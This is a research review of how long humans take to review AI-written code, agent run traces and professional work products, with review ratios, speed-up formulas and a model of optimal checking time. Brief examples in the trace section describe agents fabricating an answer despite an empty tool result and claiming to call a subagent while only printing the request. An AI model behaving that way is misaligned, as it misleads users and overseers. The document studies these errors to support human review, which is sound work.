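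Practitioners say they check AI-written code more carefully. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asking matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes. For AI-written changes, 61.1% said they require more evidence, and 43.9% would block approval if they still had doubts, compared with 19.4% for human-written changes. Respondents also gave higher priority to running AI-written code on their own machine, and more often chose to rewrite part of the logic as a check. Both would take extra minutes that a timer on the review page may miss.

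When busy, people may not review code the way they say they do. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but more complex code made them more likely to accept a wrong revision.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) analyses what practitioners write about the subject. Some developers say they already spend more time reviewing AI code than writing code, and one finds a few hours of reviewing more draining than writing for twice as long. Others predict that review will become "performative" as the number of changes exceeds what reviewers can read. These comments suggest why review time might rise or fall, but they don't show by how much.

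### METR's maintainers

METR collected the times that the repository data lack in a study published in March 2026. Four active maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes. These were attempts by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, to resolve 95 real issues from SWE-bench Verified. For each change, the maintainers decided whether to accept it or request changes, and rated how close it was to being ready to merge. They also reported how long the review took and how long they would need to write a proper solution from scratch.

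With these two answers, one could calculate a review ratio for each change using the same expert's time for both parts, which would avoid dividing a maintainer's review time by an outsider's completion time. However, both times would be self-reported, and the completion time would be an estimate for work the maintainer never did.

METR's main finding is that maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automated tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistent human judgement. To make that adjustment, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged, without saying which changes came from people. The maintainers accepted only 68%, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with a raw rate of 34% scores 50%.

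The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so its 95% margin of error is roughly 13 percentage points either way. It also makes the rejected changes look worse than the maintainers thought they were. They rated about 85% of the human-written solutions as at least 80% ready to merge, so many of the disagreements were probably about finishing touches. Still, the same change can pass one careful review and fail another, so the time one review takes doesn't measure how long it takes to reach a reliable decision.

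The review conditions would also affect the reported times. The changes were small, with human-written solutions averaging about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR comparison. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, so they had little reason to rush. They couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, which may have slowed them down. But they saw about three AI attempts at each issue on average, and a maintainer who already knows what a correct solution looks like can review the next attempt faster.

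## Reading the record of an agent run

A pull request shows the finished change, but not the failed commands, abandoned plans and wrong guesses that came before it. These are in the agent's trace, which can be hundreds of steps long. People read traces to find out why a run failed, or whether the agent's work supports a plausible answer.

The few published times for reading an agent's trace range from 8 minutes for a single reviewer to 120 person-minutes for a first reading and four checks. They come from researchers building collections of labelled errors to test automatic reviewers. The people reading the traces had to record what they found in a fixed form, a step that someone reading a trace for their own purposes could skip.

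### What a trace contains

Most agents work in a loop. The language model writes a plan for its next step, takes an action such as searching the web or running code, and receives the result, called an observation. It then uses the result to plan the next step. The trace records these steps and, if several agents work together, their messages to each other, such as instructions from a coordinating agent and reports back to it.

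*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) gives a four-step example from an industrial maintenance system. The user asks whether there were anomalies in the water flow of a cooling machine during one week in April 2020. One agent downloads the week's sensor data, then lists the contents of the file and finds the right sensor. A second agent runs an anomaly-detection tool, which returns nothing. A third agent tells the user that there were anomalies. The answer sounds plausible, and a reviewer can tell that the agent made it up only from the empty result in the third step.

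Trace lengths are hard to compare because some researchers count messages, some steps, and some spans (single logged operations, such as one call to a model or a tool). Steps also vary in length. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected failed runs from five sources. Runs from one source, which involved using websites, averaged 59 steps and 131,000 characters, while runs from another, which involved service tasks, averaged 55 steps but only 23,000 characters.

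### What reviewers look for

The most basic question in reviewing a run is whether it succeeded. In most studies of traces, the reviewers already knew that the run had failed, and the published times don't show separately how long it takes to determine whether a run succeeded.

When a run has failed, the reviewer may want to know where it first went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define this point for their dataset, Who&When. An action is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one, and letting the run proceed properly from there, would have made the run succeed. If there are several, the earliest counts. Reviewers don't rerun the agent, so they have to judge what would have happened.

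One travel-planning run in LongRCA Bench shows why finding the cause of an error can be difficult. The agent responsible for accommodation recorded nightly prices as totals for a two-night stay, and other agents used these prices to build the itinerary. A later check corrected a mistake in the budget for food and activities but did not correct the lodging total. A reader who starts from the end finds a wrong budget and a failed check, and has to work back to step 73 to find the cause.

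Finding every error takes even more work. For a pilot study in *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators inspected each step of 50 failed runs and agreed on 381 errors, an average of 7.6 per run. Only one error in each run was critical. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 62%, while 31% persisted to the end. The remaining 7% stayed in the run but did no harm. For example, one agent counted four search results as two but never used the number. A reviewer looking for the cause of a failure therefore has to rule out several other errors.

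### Minutes per run

Badave and colleagues report the shortest times, 8 to 12 minutes per run. Their reviewers looked for "hallucinations", which in this paper include skipped steps and agents acting outside their role. They read the task, noted the number of steps, and then checked at each step that the right agent was acting, that its action followed from its reasoning, and that the observation supported what came next. They recorded the type and location of any hallucination and the reason for their verdict. Failure alone didn't make a run count as hallucinated, so reviewers didn't have to explain every failure.

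An AI judge's verdict may have shortened these times by showing reviewers where to look. The paper describes the reviewers as working without access to the verdict, but it also explains that the file for each run included it and that reviewers had instructions to ignore it at first.

In Who&When, three experts named the agent and the step responsible for each of 184 failures. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or 84.3 hours in total, which comes to 27.5 minutes of their combined time per run. Each expert first labelled a third of the runs, about 61. The three then discussed every label that the expert who made it was unsure about (15% to 30% of each expert's labels) until they all agreed. Finally, each expert went through another's labels. The 27.5 minutes apparently cover all three stages, in which case the first reading alone took less.

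When an agent had searched the web without finding the answer, the experts read the trace and also visited the websites to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

Most of the runs in Who&When were short, however, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues report a median of ten steps. Of the 184 runs, 126 came from automatically generated teams of agents and had at most ten steps. The other 58 came from a hand-built system and had up to 130 steps. The researchers tried that system on only 30 of the available questions from GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants, because its long logs were so hard to annotate. The average would probably have been higher with more of the long runs.

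*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) asked annotators to find every error in 148 agent runs, which were attempts at GAIA questions and at bug fixes from SWE-bench. The annotators, who had experience with software engineering and debugging logs, went through the model and tool calls in order. For each error they recorded its location, one of about 20 categories, the evidence, a description and the severity. In one run, for example, the agent said it would call its search agent, but its code only printed the request on the screen. Annotators also scored each run as a whole from 1 to 5 on reliability, security, planning and adherence to instructions.

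The first review of the record took 30 minutes on average for a GAIA run and 40 for a SWE-bench run. Machine-learning researchers then made four checks, which the paper counts at 20 minutes each, for a total of about 110 person-minutes per GAIA run and 120 per SWE-bench run. The 30- and 40-minute figures are the better estimates of how long one person needs.

Even the totals may overstate the average, because the paper reports check results for only 63 runs. If nobody checked the others, the average over the whole collection was about 66 person-minutes.

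| Study | Question | Length of run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badave and colleagues | Is there a hallucination, of what type, and where? | 4 steps in the printed example | 8–12 min |
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | Which agent and which step caused the failure? | median 10 steps, mean 22 messages | 27.5 person-minutes, apparently with discussion and a cross-check |
| Deshpande and colleagues, GAIA | What are all the errors, and how good was the run overall? | mean 8.3 spans | 30 min, or 110 person-minutes with four checks |
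| Deshpande and colleagues, SWE-bench | the same | mean 32.6 spans | 40 min, or 120 person-minutes with four checks |

A first reading takes longer when the reviewer has to find more, although the studies also differ in their runs and reviewers. Length seems to matter less. The SWE-bench runs had four times as many spans as the GAIA runs but took only a third longer to review. Annotators spent about 3.6 minutes per span on GAIA and 1.2 on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench spans may have been simpler to judge, or the annotators may have looked at each one less closely.

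Reviewers in TRAIL spent part of their time writing up small faults. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of the 841 errors. A reviewer who cares only about serious mistakes could skip writing up many of these, but would still have to read the steps that contain them.

### What a labelled run costs

In *MAADBENCH*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) price these times at $20 an hour, which comes to about $38 per run for TRAIL and $9.20 for Who&When. The TRAIL figure assumes that every run received all four checks. At 66 person-minutes per run, it would be $22.

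Ma and colleagues give the right figure for Who&When but explain it incorrectly. They write that all three experts labelled every run, each spending 27.5 minutes per run, which would total 82.5 person-minutes and cost $27.50. Their $9.20 is the price of 27.5 minutes in total, which is what the original Who&When paper supports.

Deshpande and colleagues paid annotators $12.66 per run. That is $19 to $25 an hour for 30 to 40 minutes of work, so the payment presumably didn't cover the checks. At $20 an hour, the reviews by Badave and colleagues would cost between $2.70 and $4 each.

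Having a model do the labelling is cheaper. Ma and colleagues cite an average of $1.80 per run for MAST, a collection in which OpenAI's o1 did most of the labelling and people checked part of it. Their own method costs almost nothing per label because they assemble each task from small problems with known answers, so a program can identify the wrong steps. The method only works for tasks built this way, which excludes most of what people ask agents to do.

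### Too long to read from start to finish

In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. The average run was 65,100 tokens, close to the 60,000-token record assumed at the start. The table converts their figures to reading times, using 0.75 words per token and Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute.

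| Text | Tokens | Words | Time to read once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's reasoning only, mean | 15,300 | 11,500 | 48 min |
| Whole run, median | 39,400 | 29,600 | 2 h 4 min |
| Whole run, mean | 65,100 | 48,800 | 3 h 25 min |
| Whole run, 90th percentile | 152,000 | 114,000 | 8 h |

Reading the whole collection once would take about 4,250 hours, or half a year of full-time work for each of the four annotators. Three quarters of the text is tool output, mainly search results and web pages. A reviewer could save much of that time by reading only the agent's reasoning, but would not see whether the pages supported it.

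Reading only the end of a run would also miss many critical errors, since only 46% fell in the last third of the run. In LongRCA Bench, agents continued for a median of 48 steps after the error that caused the run to fail.

Liang and colleagues considered it "prohibitively slow" for annotators to read every run from beginning to end, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 read each run first, along with the correct answer, and propose a few regions where the critical error might be. An annotator then checked the proposals against the trace and could move, relabel or reject them. They instructed annotators to start from the final answer, follow it back through the claims and sources it rested on, and then read forward to find the first harmful decision.

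This is a sensible way to search, and model-written drafts may save a lot of time, but the review then depends on the model. If none of the regions the model proposes contains the real cause, an annotator may settle for a later error that looks convincing. Only one person labelled each run, so there was no independent second label to check against.

The final collection also leaves out many of the most awkward cases. Annotators discarded 431 of the 1,674 runs that an automatic check had marked as failed. Some had acceptable answers or incomplete records. In others, several errors mattered equally, so no single step caused the failure, and people reviewing real failures have to deal with such runs too.

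LongRCA Bench gave its annotators the complete history of each run, along with a model's factual summaries to help them navigate it. The summaries contained no opinion on what had gone wrong. The runs averaged 182,000 characters, or about 30,000 words at six characters per word, including the space. Plain reading of that much text takes a little over two hours.

The same conversion gives absurd results for TRAIL. Its raw log files averaged 287,000 tokens for GAIA runs and 617,000 for SWE-bench runs. Reading them would take 15 and 32 hours at that rate, but annotators spent 30 and 40 minutes. Much of a raw log is timestamps, identifiers and other formatting, and the same messages probably appear again each time the agent calls the model. The annotators therefore had far less to read than the full token counts, so dividing their minutes by those counts doesn't give a meaningful reading rate.

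### How often two reviewers name the same step

If two people blame different steps for the same failed run, either at least one of them is wrong or the run has no single clear cause. For LongRCA Bench, 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science labelled the runs independently. Of these runs, 294 received labels from more than one student, which gave 310 pairs of labels to compare.

| Two annotators of the same run | Share of pairs |
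|---|---|
| named the same responsible agent | 66.1% |
| named the same step | 40.3% |
| named steps at most 5 apart | 50.3% |
| named steps more than 20 apart | 38.1% |

The annotators named the same step in 40% of pairs, far more than they would have by guessing, since the runs averaged 156 steps. They mostly either chose nearly the same step or blamed a different part of the run altogether, and only 11.6% of pairs were between 6 and 20 steps apart. Two experts later settled the disagreements, and the researchers dropped 60 of 1,200 runs, some because they remained ambiguous.

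Qi and colleagues report agreement as kappa, whose formula is:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the share of judgements on which reviewers agree, and C is the share on which they would agree by chance. Annotators in the pilot study marked each step as right or wrong, and their kappa was 0.538, which is conventionally called moderate agreement.

Suppose two reviewers each mark 10% of steps as errors. They would agree on 82% of steps by chance alone, because both leave most steps unmarked. A kappa of 0.538 then corresponds to agreement on about 92% of steps, but when one reviewer marks a step as an error, the other marks it only 58% of the time.

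Qi and colleagues report much higher agreement on the single critical step in their main collection. Kappa was 0.91 for customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for coding runs, which averaged 120. Pairs of annotators named the same step in 91.2% of cases for customer service and 66.7% for coding. These percentages are almost the same as kappa because, with so many steps to choose from, agreement by chance is close to zero.

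The coding figure leaves out the hardest runs. The researchers started with 110 runs and dropped the 24 on which no two of the three annotators agreed. Counting those as zero agreement lowers the figure from 66.7% to about 52%, which is much closer to the figure for LongRCA Bench.

Annotators also had more help, because they saw which tests or requirements the run had failed and which steps three AI models had proposed as critical. Seeing the same suggestions can lead annotators to agree even when the suggestions are wrong. Qi and colleagues checked for this and found that no one model consistently determined the labels. On coding runs, the final label matched the three models' proposals in 31% to 56% of cases. On customer-service runs, however, it matched one model's proposal in 77% of cases. Annotators could also have followed different models on different runs.

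Badave and colleagues report a kappa of 0.456 between an AI judge and human reviewers, which doesn't measure how well two people would agree.

### How far to trust TRAIL's labels

TRAIL has the most detailed account of review time for agent runs, so the quality of its reviews matters. Checks of those reviews changed the labels of only 5.6% of spans in SWE-bench runs and 5.3% in GAIA runs, and Deshpande and colleagues conclude from this that agreement was high. These percentages have the same weakness as the 92% in the invented example, because most spans contain no error and nobody disputes them. In the whole collection, 29% of spans have at least one error. If errors were about as common in the checked runs, the number of spans with changed labels was nearly a fifth of the number with errors.

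The checkers also revised existing labels instead of starting from scratch. A checker can easily accept a label that looks reasonable, and can even more easily overlook an error that the first annotator missed. The students in LongRCA Bench worked independently, which is a harder test.

The counts are also puzzling. The 30 SWE-bench runs that were checked have 444 spans in total, but the paper's statistics list 31 SWE-bench runs with 1,010 spans. Either the checkers counted only certain kinds of span, or they checked a different set of runs.

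Ma and colleagues object that TRAIL's labels come from people or models, so their quality isn't guaranteed. The objection is fair, although it applies to almost every review that requires human judgement. They also mistakenly list TRAIL as labelling only whole runs, when its labels include the location of each error in the trace.

A more important limit on the timings is that annotators didn't check anything outside the trace. If an agent copied a false figure from a web page, its steps could still look consistent. A reviewer who has to rely on the answer would also need to check the sources, and Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that this would add to the 30 or 40 minutes.

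## Review time as a share of the time to do the work

Thirty minutes of review is a small fraction of a task that would have taken a person a week, but three-quarters of one that would have taken 40 minutes. Calculating this review ratio requires both times for the same task, and few studies report both. The broadest study that does is from OpenAI and covers occupations from law to film editing.

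### GDPval's 27%

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a document, spreadsheet or video.

The timings cover a public subset of 220 tasks. The professionals reported how long each task takes in real life, and reviewers from the same occupation checked the figures and corrected errors. The reported average was 404 minutes. Other experts graded the AI systems' work while monitoring software recorded their time. They took 109 minutes on average, counting only each expert's first grading of a given task. Review therefore took 27% of the reported time to do the work.

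The completion time in this ratio is less reliable than the review time. A summary table in the same paper gives a mean of 9.49 hours for the 220 tasks, which would lower the ratio to 19%. The paper doesn't explain why this differs from the 404 minutes. Perhaps the table averages the estimates of everyone who rated a task, while the 404-minute figure uses only the estimate from whoever wrote the task.

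*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) uses newer expert times for the same 220 tasks, with a median of 2.34 hours, compared with five hours in OpenAI's table. If the mean fell in the same proportion, the ratio of review time to work time would rise to about 41%.

The 109-minute review time is also an imperfect estimate of how long it takes to approve one piece of work, because graders read the request and the reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled products, and wrote detailed reasons. If they compared two products and split their time evenly, each product took 55 minutes, or 13% of the completion time. Approving one product would probably take longer than that, because the reviewer still has to read the request and the files. It may even take more than 109 minutes, because someone who has to sign a spreadsheet may need to check figures that a grader can skip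 when ranking two. Two graders agreed 71% of the time, so this much review often didn't settle which product was better.

Graders were also new to each task, while the task's author had done the work before, which raises the ratio. Graders got faster when they graded the same task again, so 109 minutes is too high an estimate for someone who reviews several drafts of the same work.

The ratio of review time to work time probably differs between occupations. At median wages, review cost $86 per task and the work itself cost $361, so review cost 24% as much as the work. If review took 27% of the work time on every task, it would also cost 27% as much.

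### Try once, then fix

Patwardhan and colleagues use these times to estimate how much time an AI model saves. In their simplest scenario, an expert gets one draft from the model, reviews it, and redoes the task from scratch if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the time the model takes, R is review time, H is completion time and w is the share of drafts the expert accepts. For w, they use the model's win rate, which is how often graders preferred its product to the human one.

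OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and won 39% of the time. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Dividing 404 by 360 gives a speed-up of 1.12. These are results for the models of 2025:

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up with one try | Speed-up with retries until a draft wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
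| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o made the expert slower, although it produced a draft in little over a minute. Trying a model saves time only if its acceptance rate, w, is greater than (M + R)/H. Since M is small, this threshold is only slightly higher than the review ratio, R/H. Here the threshold is about 28%, and o4-mini barely reached it.

If the expert keeps asking for new drafts, each one takes M + R minutes. Getting an accepted draft takes 1/w attempts on average, so the expected time is (M + R)/w. That works out to 2.6 drafts and 291 minutes for GPT-5, and eight drafts and nearly 15 hours for GPT-4o. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that this overestimates the time, because a real expert would improve the request after each failure and review the next draft faster.

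The formula leaves out the time spent reviewing human work, which many employers also require. If a colleague also spent 109 minutes reviewing every human product, the work would take 513 minutes without GPT-5 and about 426 with it, and GPT-5's speed-up would rise to 1.20. The formula also assumes that the reviewer never accepts a bad draft, and it doesn't count the damage one can do.

### The ceiling on the speed-up

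However good the model gets, someone who reviews every output still has to specify the task, wait for the draft and review it. The speed-up can therefore never exceed

H / (P + L + V)

where P is the time spent specifying, L is waiting time and V is review time. Lijo derives this limit and compares it to Amdahl's law in computing, by which the part of a program that can't run faster limits the speed of the whole. With GPT-5's times and no time for specifying, the ceiling is 404 divided by 113.5, or about 3.6. A model that answered instantly would raise it only to 3.7.

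When OpenAI announced the benchmark, it said that frontier models can complete the tasks "roughly 100x faster" than experts. That figure counts only the model's running time. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), AI agents took a median of seven to twelve minutes on audit tasks that auditors estimated would take them two to twelve hours. The benchmark's estimates leave out senior review and corrections and, according to the paper, don't establish equivalent savings in practice.

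The ceiling of 3.6 is probably generous in one respect, because it leaves out the time needed to write instructions, which the GDPval tasks supplied in full. If an expert needed 30 minutes to write them, the ceiling would fall to 2.8. Shorter instructions would take less time to write, but GPT-5 did worse when they were cut to 42% of their original length, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

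The ceiling is roughly one divided by the review ratio, so it is as uncertain as that ratio. It would be 5.0 with the 9.49-hour mean and about 2.3 with the shorter times that *Joules-to-GDP* suggests.

Better models bring the speed-up closer to the ceiling without raising the ceiling much, and they make review a larger share of the remaining time. Review takes up 30% of the 360 minutes with GPT-5, but would take up 96% of the time with an equally fast model whose drafts the expert always accepted.

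The same arithmetic can be used to check reported gains. In a May survey by METR (2026), participants reported a median threefold speed-up from AI tools. Someone who reviewed everything could achieve this only if specifying, waiting, reviewing and repairing together took no more than a third of the time the work would take unaided. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Its own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any group, perhaps because they knew people had overestimated such gains before.

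### What repair adds

An expert who finds two wrong figures in a good report will correct them rather than start again. The time these corrections take therefore determines where the speed-up falls between 1.12 and the ceiling.

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 gives rough estimates of the time needed to make an agent's code ready to merge. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. It passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR then examined 15 of its code changes by hand and found that none could be merged as it was. The average change needed an estimated 42 minutes of further work, which is 54% of the maintainers' average time.

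The four changes that passed the tests needed 26 minutes on average, and none needed less than 15, so the other 11 must have averaged about 48 minutes. The changes that passed mostly lacked tests of their own, documentation or proper formatting. Each fault may be quick to fix, but all 15 changes had at least three of the five kinds METR looked for.

METR calls these estimates "very rough". The people who made them had not written the original solutions, and they could compare the agent's work with a finished human version, which a reviewer normally doesn't have. The 42 minutes cover only the repair, not the time needed to find the faults.

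Some losing drafts don't need repair. Patwardhan and colleagues had additional experts rate a sample of the GPT-5 products that had lost to the human version. The experts rated GPT-5's product "bad" or "catastrophic" about 29% of the time and better than the human version 23% of the time. The rest of the time, they mostly judged it acceptable but weaker.

The table shows how much the speed-up depends on what happens to a losing draft. For illustration only, it applies METR's 54% to all occupations. Lijo gives the two extremes, and the middle rows follow from the figures above.

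| What the expert does when GPT-5's draft loses | Expected time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| redoes the whole task | 360 min | 1.12 |
| repairs the draft in 54% of the completion time | 246 min | 1.64 |
| redoes the task only if the draft is bad or catastrophic | 185 min | 2.2 |
| uses the draft as it is | 113.5 min | 3.56 |

The result in the third row is attractive, but it holds only if the expert can recognise the bad drafts. The experts who rated the losing drafts disagreed with the original graders on nearly a quarter of them.

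### Review during the work itself

A developer who works with an AI tool reviews its output in small pieces throughout the day. METR measured this in the trial that Lijo re-analysed, in which AI tools slowed developers down by an estimated 19%. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers worked on tasks in projects they had contributed to for five years on average. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet built in.

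The researchers labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, at roughly ten-second intervals. In the 44 usable recordings where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. On an average task of two hours, 9% is about 11 minutes.

The AI wrote only part of the code, and developers didn't use AI at all in 16.4% of the recordings, so this figure is not a review ratio for a finished piece of work. It also seems to exclude time spent testing the AI's code, since testing had a separate label. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, so they spent some of the review time on code they threw away.

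Review time alone can't explain the slowdown. If review had taken no time, the developers would still have been about 8% slower with AI than without it.

After a colleague reviewed the finished change, the developer fixed whatever the colleague objected to. Lijo calculates that these fixes took 14.9 minutes per task with AI and 9.7 without, based on the 230 tasks for which developers recorded the time. The difference was not statistically significant (95% interval from 0.6 minutes less to 12.1 minutes more with AI). Both figures cover only the developer's time, as the trial didn't time the colleagues' reviews.

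These results are from the first half of 2025, and METR believes newer tools speed developers up. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both 95% intervals included zero, and METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

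In the second experiment, some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long they had spent on each task. Such overlap also makes review time hard to measure. A developer running several agents at once may review one agent's work while waiting for another, and timing each task from start to finish would count those minutes in both.

### Doing and checking in 2026

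*Joules-to-GDP* splits expert time into four parts: reading the request, using the source files, carrying out the task, and verifying the result. Zeinali and colleagues report only the totals, but they plan to release the records for each task. The split would show how much of the completion time experts spend checking their own work.

Experts who used Claude took 23% less time on average than experts who worked unassisted. Their times include prompting, waiting, review and correction. The 95% interval, which seems to cover only tasks on which an AI system matched the assisted expert, ran from 5% more time to 46% less. Different people did the assisted and unassisted work, so differences between them may explain part of the gap.

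*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) assigns every moment of a recorded programming session to one activity, with separate categories for monitoring an agent, reviewing its output and writing code by hand. This gives the share of the session spent on review. To calculate review time as a share of the time to do the work, someone would also have to time the same task without the agent.

The most direct measurement comes from clinical trials, where staff extract details from a trial's plan, or protocol, into a spreadsheet. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 coordinators each worked on two protocols. They filled in the spreadsheet by hand for one, and checked and corrected a spreadsheet that AI had filled in for the other. Checking and correcting took a median of 90 minutes, which was 60 minutes less than doing the work by hand, or 60% as long.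 Using means, the saving was 47 minutes and the ratio was 72%.

That share is far above GDPval's 27%, but it includes the time spent on corrections. Checking this kind of spreadsheet also requires finding each entry in the protocol again, which is most of the original job.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-written drafts for 24 cases and reported no significant time savings, though they rated the drafts' quality at 4.86 out of 10, where 5 meant as good as their usual work. According to the paper, they had to verify everything, even when a draft was accurate, because physicians are responsible for what they sign. The evidence on time is a rating by three people, but it suggests that review took about as long as doing the work.

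| Work | What the review time covers | Review ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Code fixes in METR's repository experiment, outside contractors | scoring one solution | about 9% |
| The same, maintainers | scoring one solution | about 40% |
| GDPval tasks | comparing two or more products and giving reasons | 19% or 27%, depending on the completion time |
| Clinical trial protocols | checking and correcting every entry | 60% (medians) or 72% (means) |

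Review time as a share of the time to do the work varies by task. It is low when the reviewer only has to give a verdict on something that took a long time to make, and high when the reviewer has to go back to the source for every item or could have done the task quickly anyway.

### When review takes longer than the work

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on delegating research to AI agents, argues that the tasks most worth delegating are also the hardest to verify. Judging whether a statistical analysis suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the analysis. The paper concludes that the researcher does nearly as much mental work with the agent as without it.

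But review can require the same knowledge as the work and still take less time. The maintainers in METR's repository experiment knew enough to fix the code themselves, but took only 3.5 minutes on average to score a solution. The argument is stronger when a reviewer can't tell from the output whether it is right. *Managing Verification Debt* points out that a researcher may then have to reproduce a result or run an experiment, which takes just as long whether or not the AI was right. If a reviewer independently repeats a four-hour analysis, then spends half an hour comparing the results, the review ratio is 113%.

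The ratio of review time to working time can also exceed 1 for short tasks, because some of the review time is fixed. In METR's repository experiment, contractors took an average of eight minutes to score a solution, while a maintainer could resolve some of the issues in five minutes, which gives a ratio of 1.6 for those issues. In GDPval, the shortest task took half an hour, and a quarter of the tasks took less than two hours and 23 minutes. The average review took 109 minutes, so any task shorter than that would have a ratio above 1 if its review took the average time, though short tasks are presumably quicker to review.

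Reviewing the same task several times can take longer than doing it. Four experts who each spent 109 minutes reviewing a GDPval product would use 436 person-minutes, compared with 404 minutes to do the work. An expert who reviewed GPT-4o's drafts until one won would spend more than twice the completion time on review alone. Longer output could also increase review time, because the reviewer has to read everything the AI wrote, even if a person might have written less. In METR's trial, developers produced 47% more code per hour of forecast work when AI was allowed, although this difference was not statistically significant.

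Someone who could do the task unaided can limit the time lost by giving up on the AI's draft, but it is hard to know when to do so. One developer in METR's trial spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before deleting the result and writing the code by hand. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026), a survey about engineers' use of AI, 18% of respondents who described the less valuable side of using agents cited the time spent on verification, which sometimes exceeded the time saved.

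People who use AI for work they couldn't do themselves don't have this option. Respondents in the same survey said much of their agent use was in unfamiliar code, fields or technologies. For them, the completion time in the review ratio is the time a more skilled person would need to do the work, and their own review may well take longer than that.

People who never chose to use the AI also do some of the review. Of 299 respondents, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. The survey's estimate of time saved doesn't subtract these hours, because it covers only the effect of respondents' own tools.

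## What extra minutes buy, and what makes checking faster

Ten more minutes of review are worth spending only if they are likely to prevent more than ten minutes of trouble later. Finding the point where this stops being true requires a detection curve, which gives the chance that a reviewer has found an existing error after a given number of minutes. Lijo derives a stopping rule from a simple detection curve.

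### Checking as search

Lijo treats checking as a search for something that may not be there, and takes the curve from B. O. Koopman's 1946 report for the US Navy. Suppose a draft contains one error, and the reviewer is equally likely to find it in any minute of looking, however long they have already searched. If finding it takes k minutes on average, the chance of finding it in a very short interval is the interval's length divided by k.

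Now divide V minutes of checking into n equal intervals. The chance of missing the error in every one of them is (1 − V/(nk))^n, which approaches e^(−V/k) as the intervals get shorter. The chance of having found the error is therefore

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/k)

With k = 5 minutes, the curve rises quickly and then flattens:

| Minutes spent | Chance of having found the error | Gain from the last five minutes |
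|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 63 points |
| 10 | 86% | 23 points |
| 15 | 95% | 9 points |
| 20 | 98% | 3 points |

### When to stop

The best time to stop also depends on how often drafts are wrong and what a missed error costs. Let q be the share of drafts that contain an error, R the minutes needed to repair an error the reviewer finds, and c the minutes an escaped error costs later. The expected total is

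V + q[s(V)R + (1 − s(V))c]

Another minute of checking costs one minute. On average it saves q(c − R)e^(−V/k)/k minutes, which is the chance of finding the error in that minute multiplied by the saving from catching it. The reviewer should stop when this saving has fallen to one minute. Solving for V gives

V* = k ln(q/q0), where q0 = k/(c − R)

If q is below q0, even the first minute doesn't pay for itself, and the best checking time is zero.

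In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to put right. q0 is therefore 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the best checking time is 5 × ln(0.10/0.0085), or about 12 minutes. Without checking, errors would take an average of 60 minutes per draft to fix. With 12 minutes of checking, the average total falls to about 18 minutes, including repairs and escaped errors.

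| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors missed | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 42% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| 30% | 17.8 min | 2.8% | 0.85% |

Surprisingly, the last column shows that a better AI model makes the work faster but no more accurate until the error rate falls below q0. Before that point, a reviewer who follows the rule checks less as the model makes fewer errors, and the two changes cancel out in their effect on accuracy.

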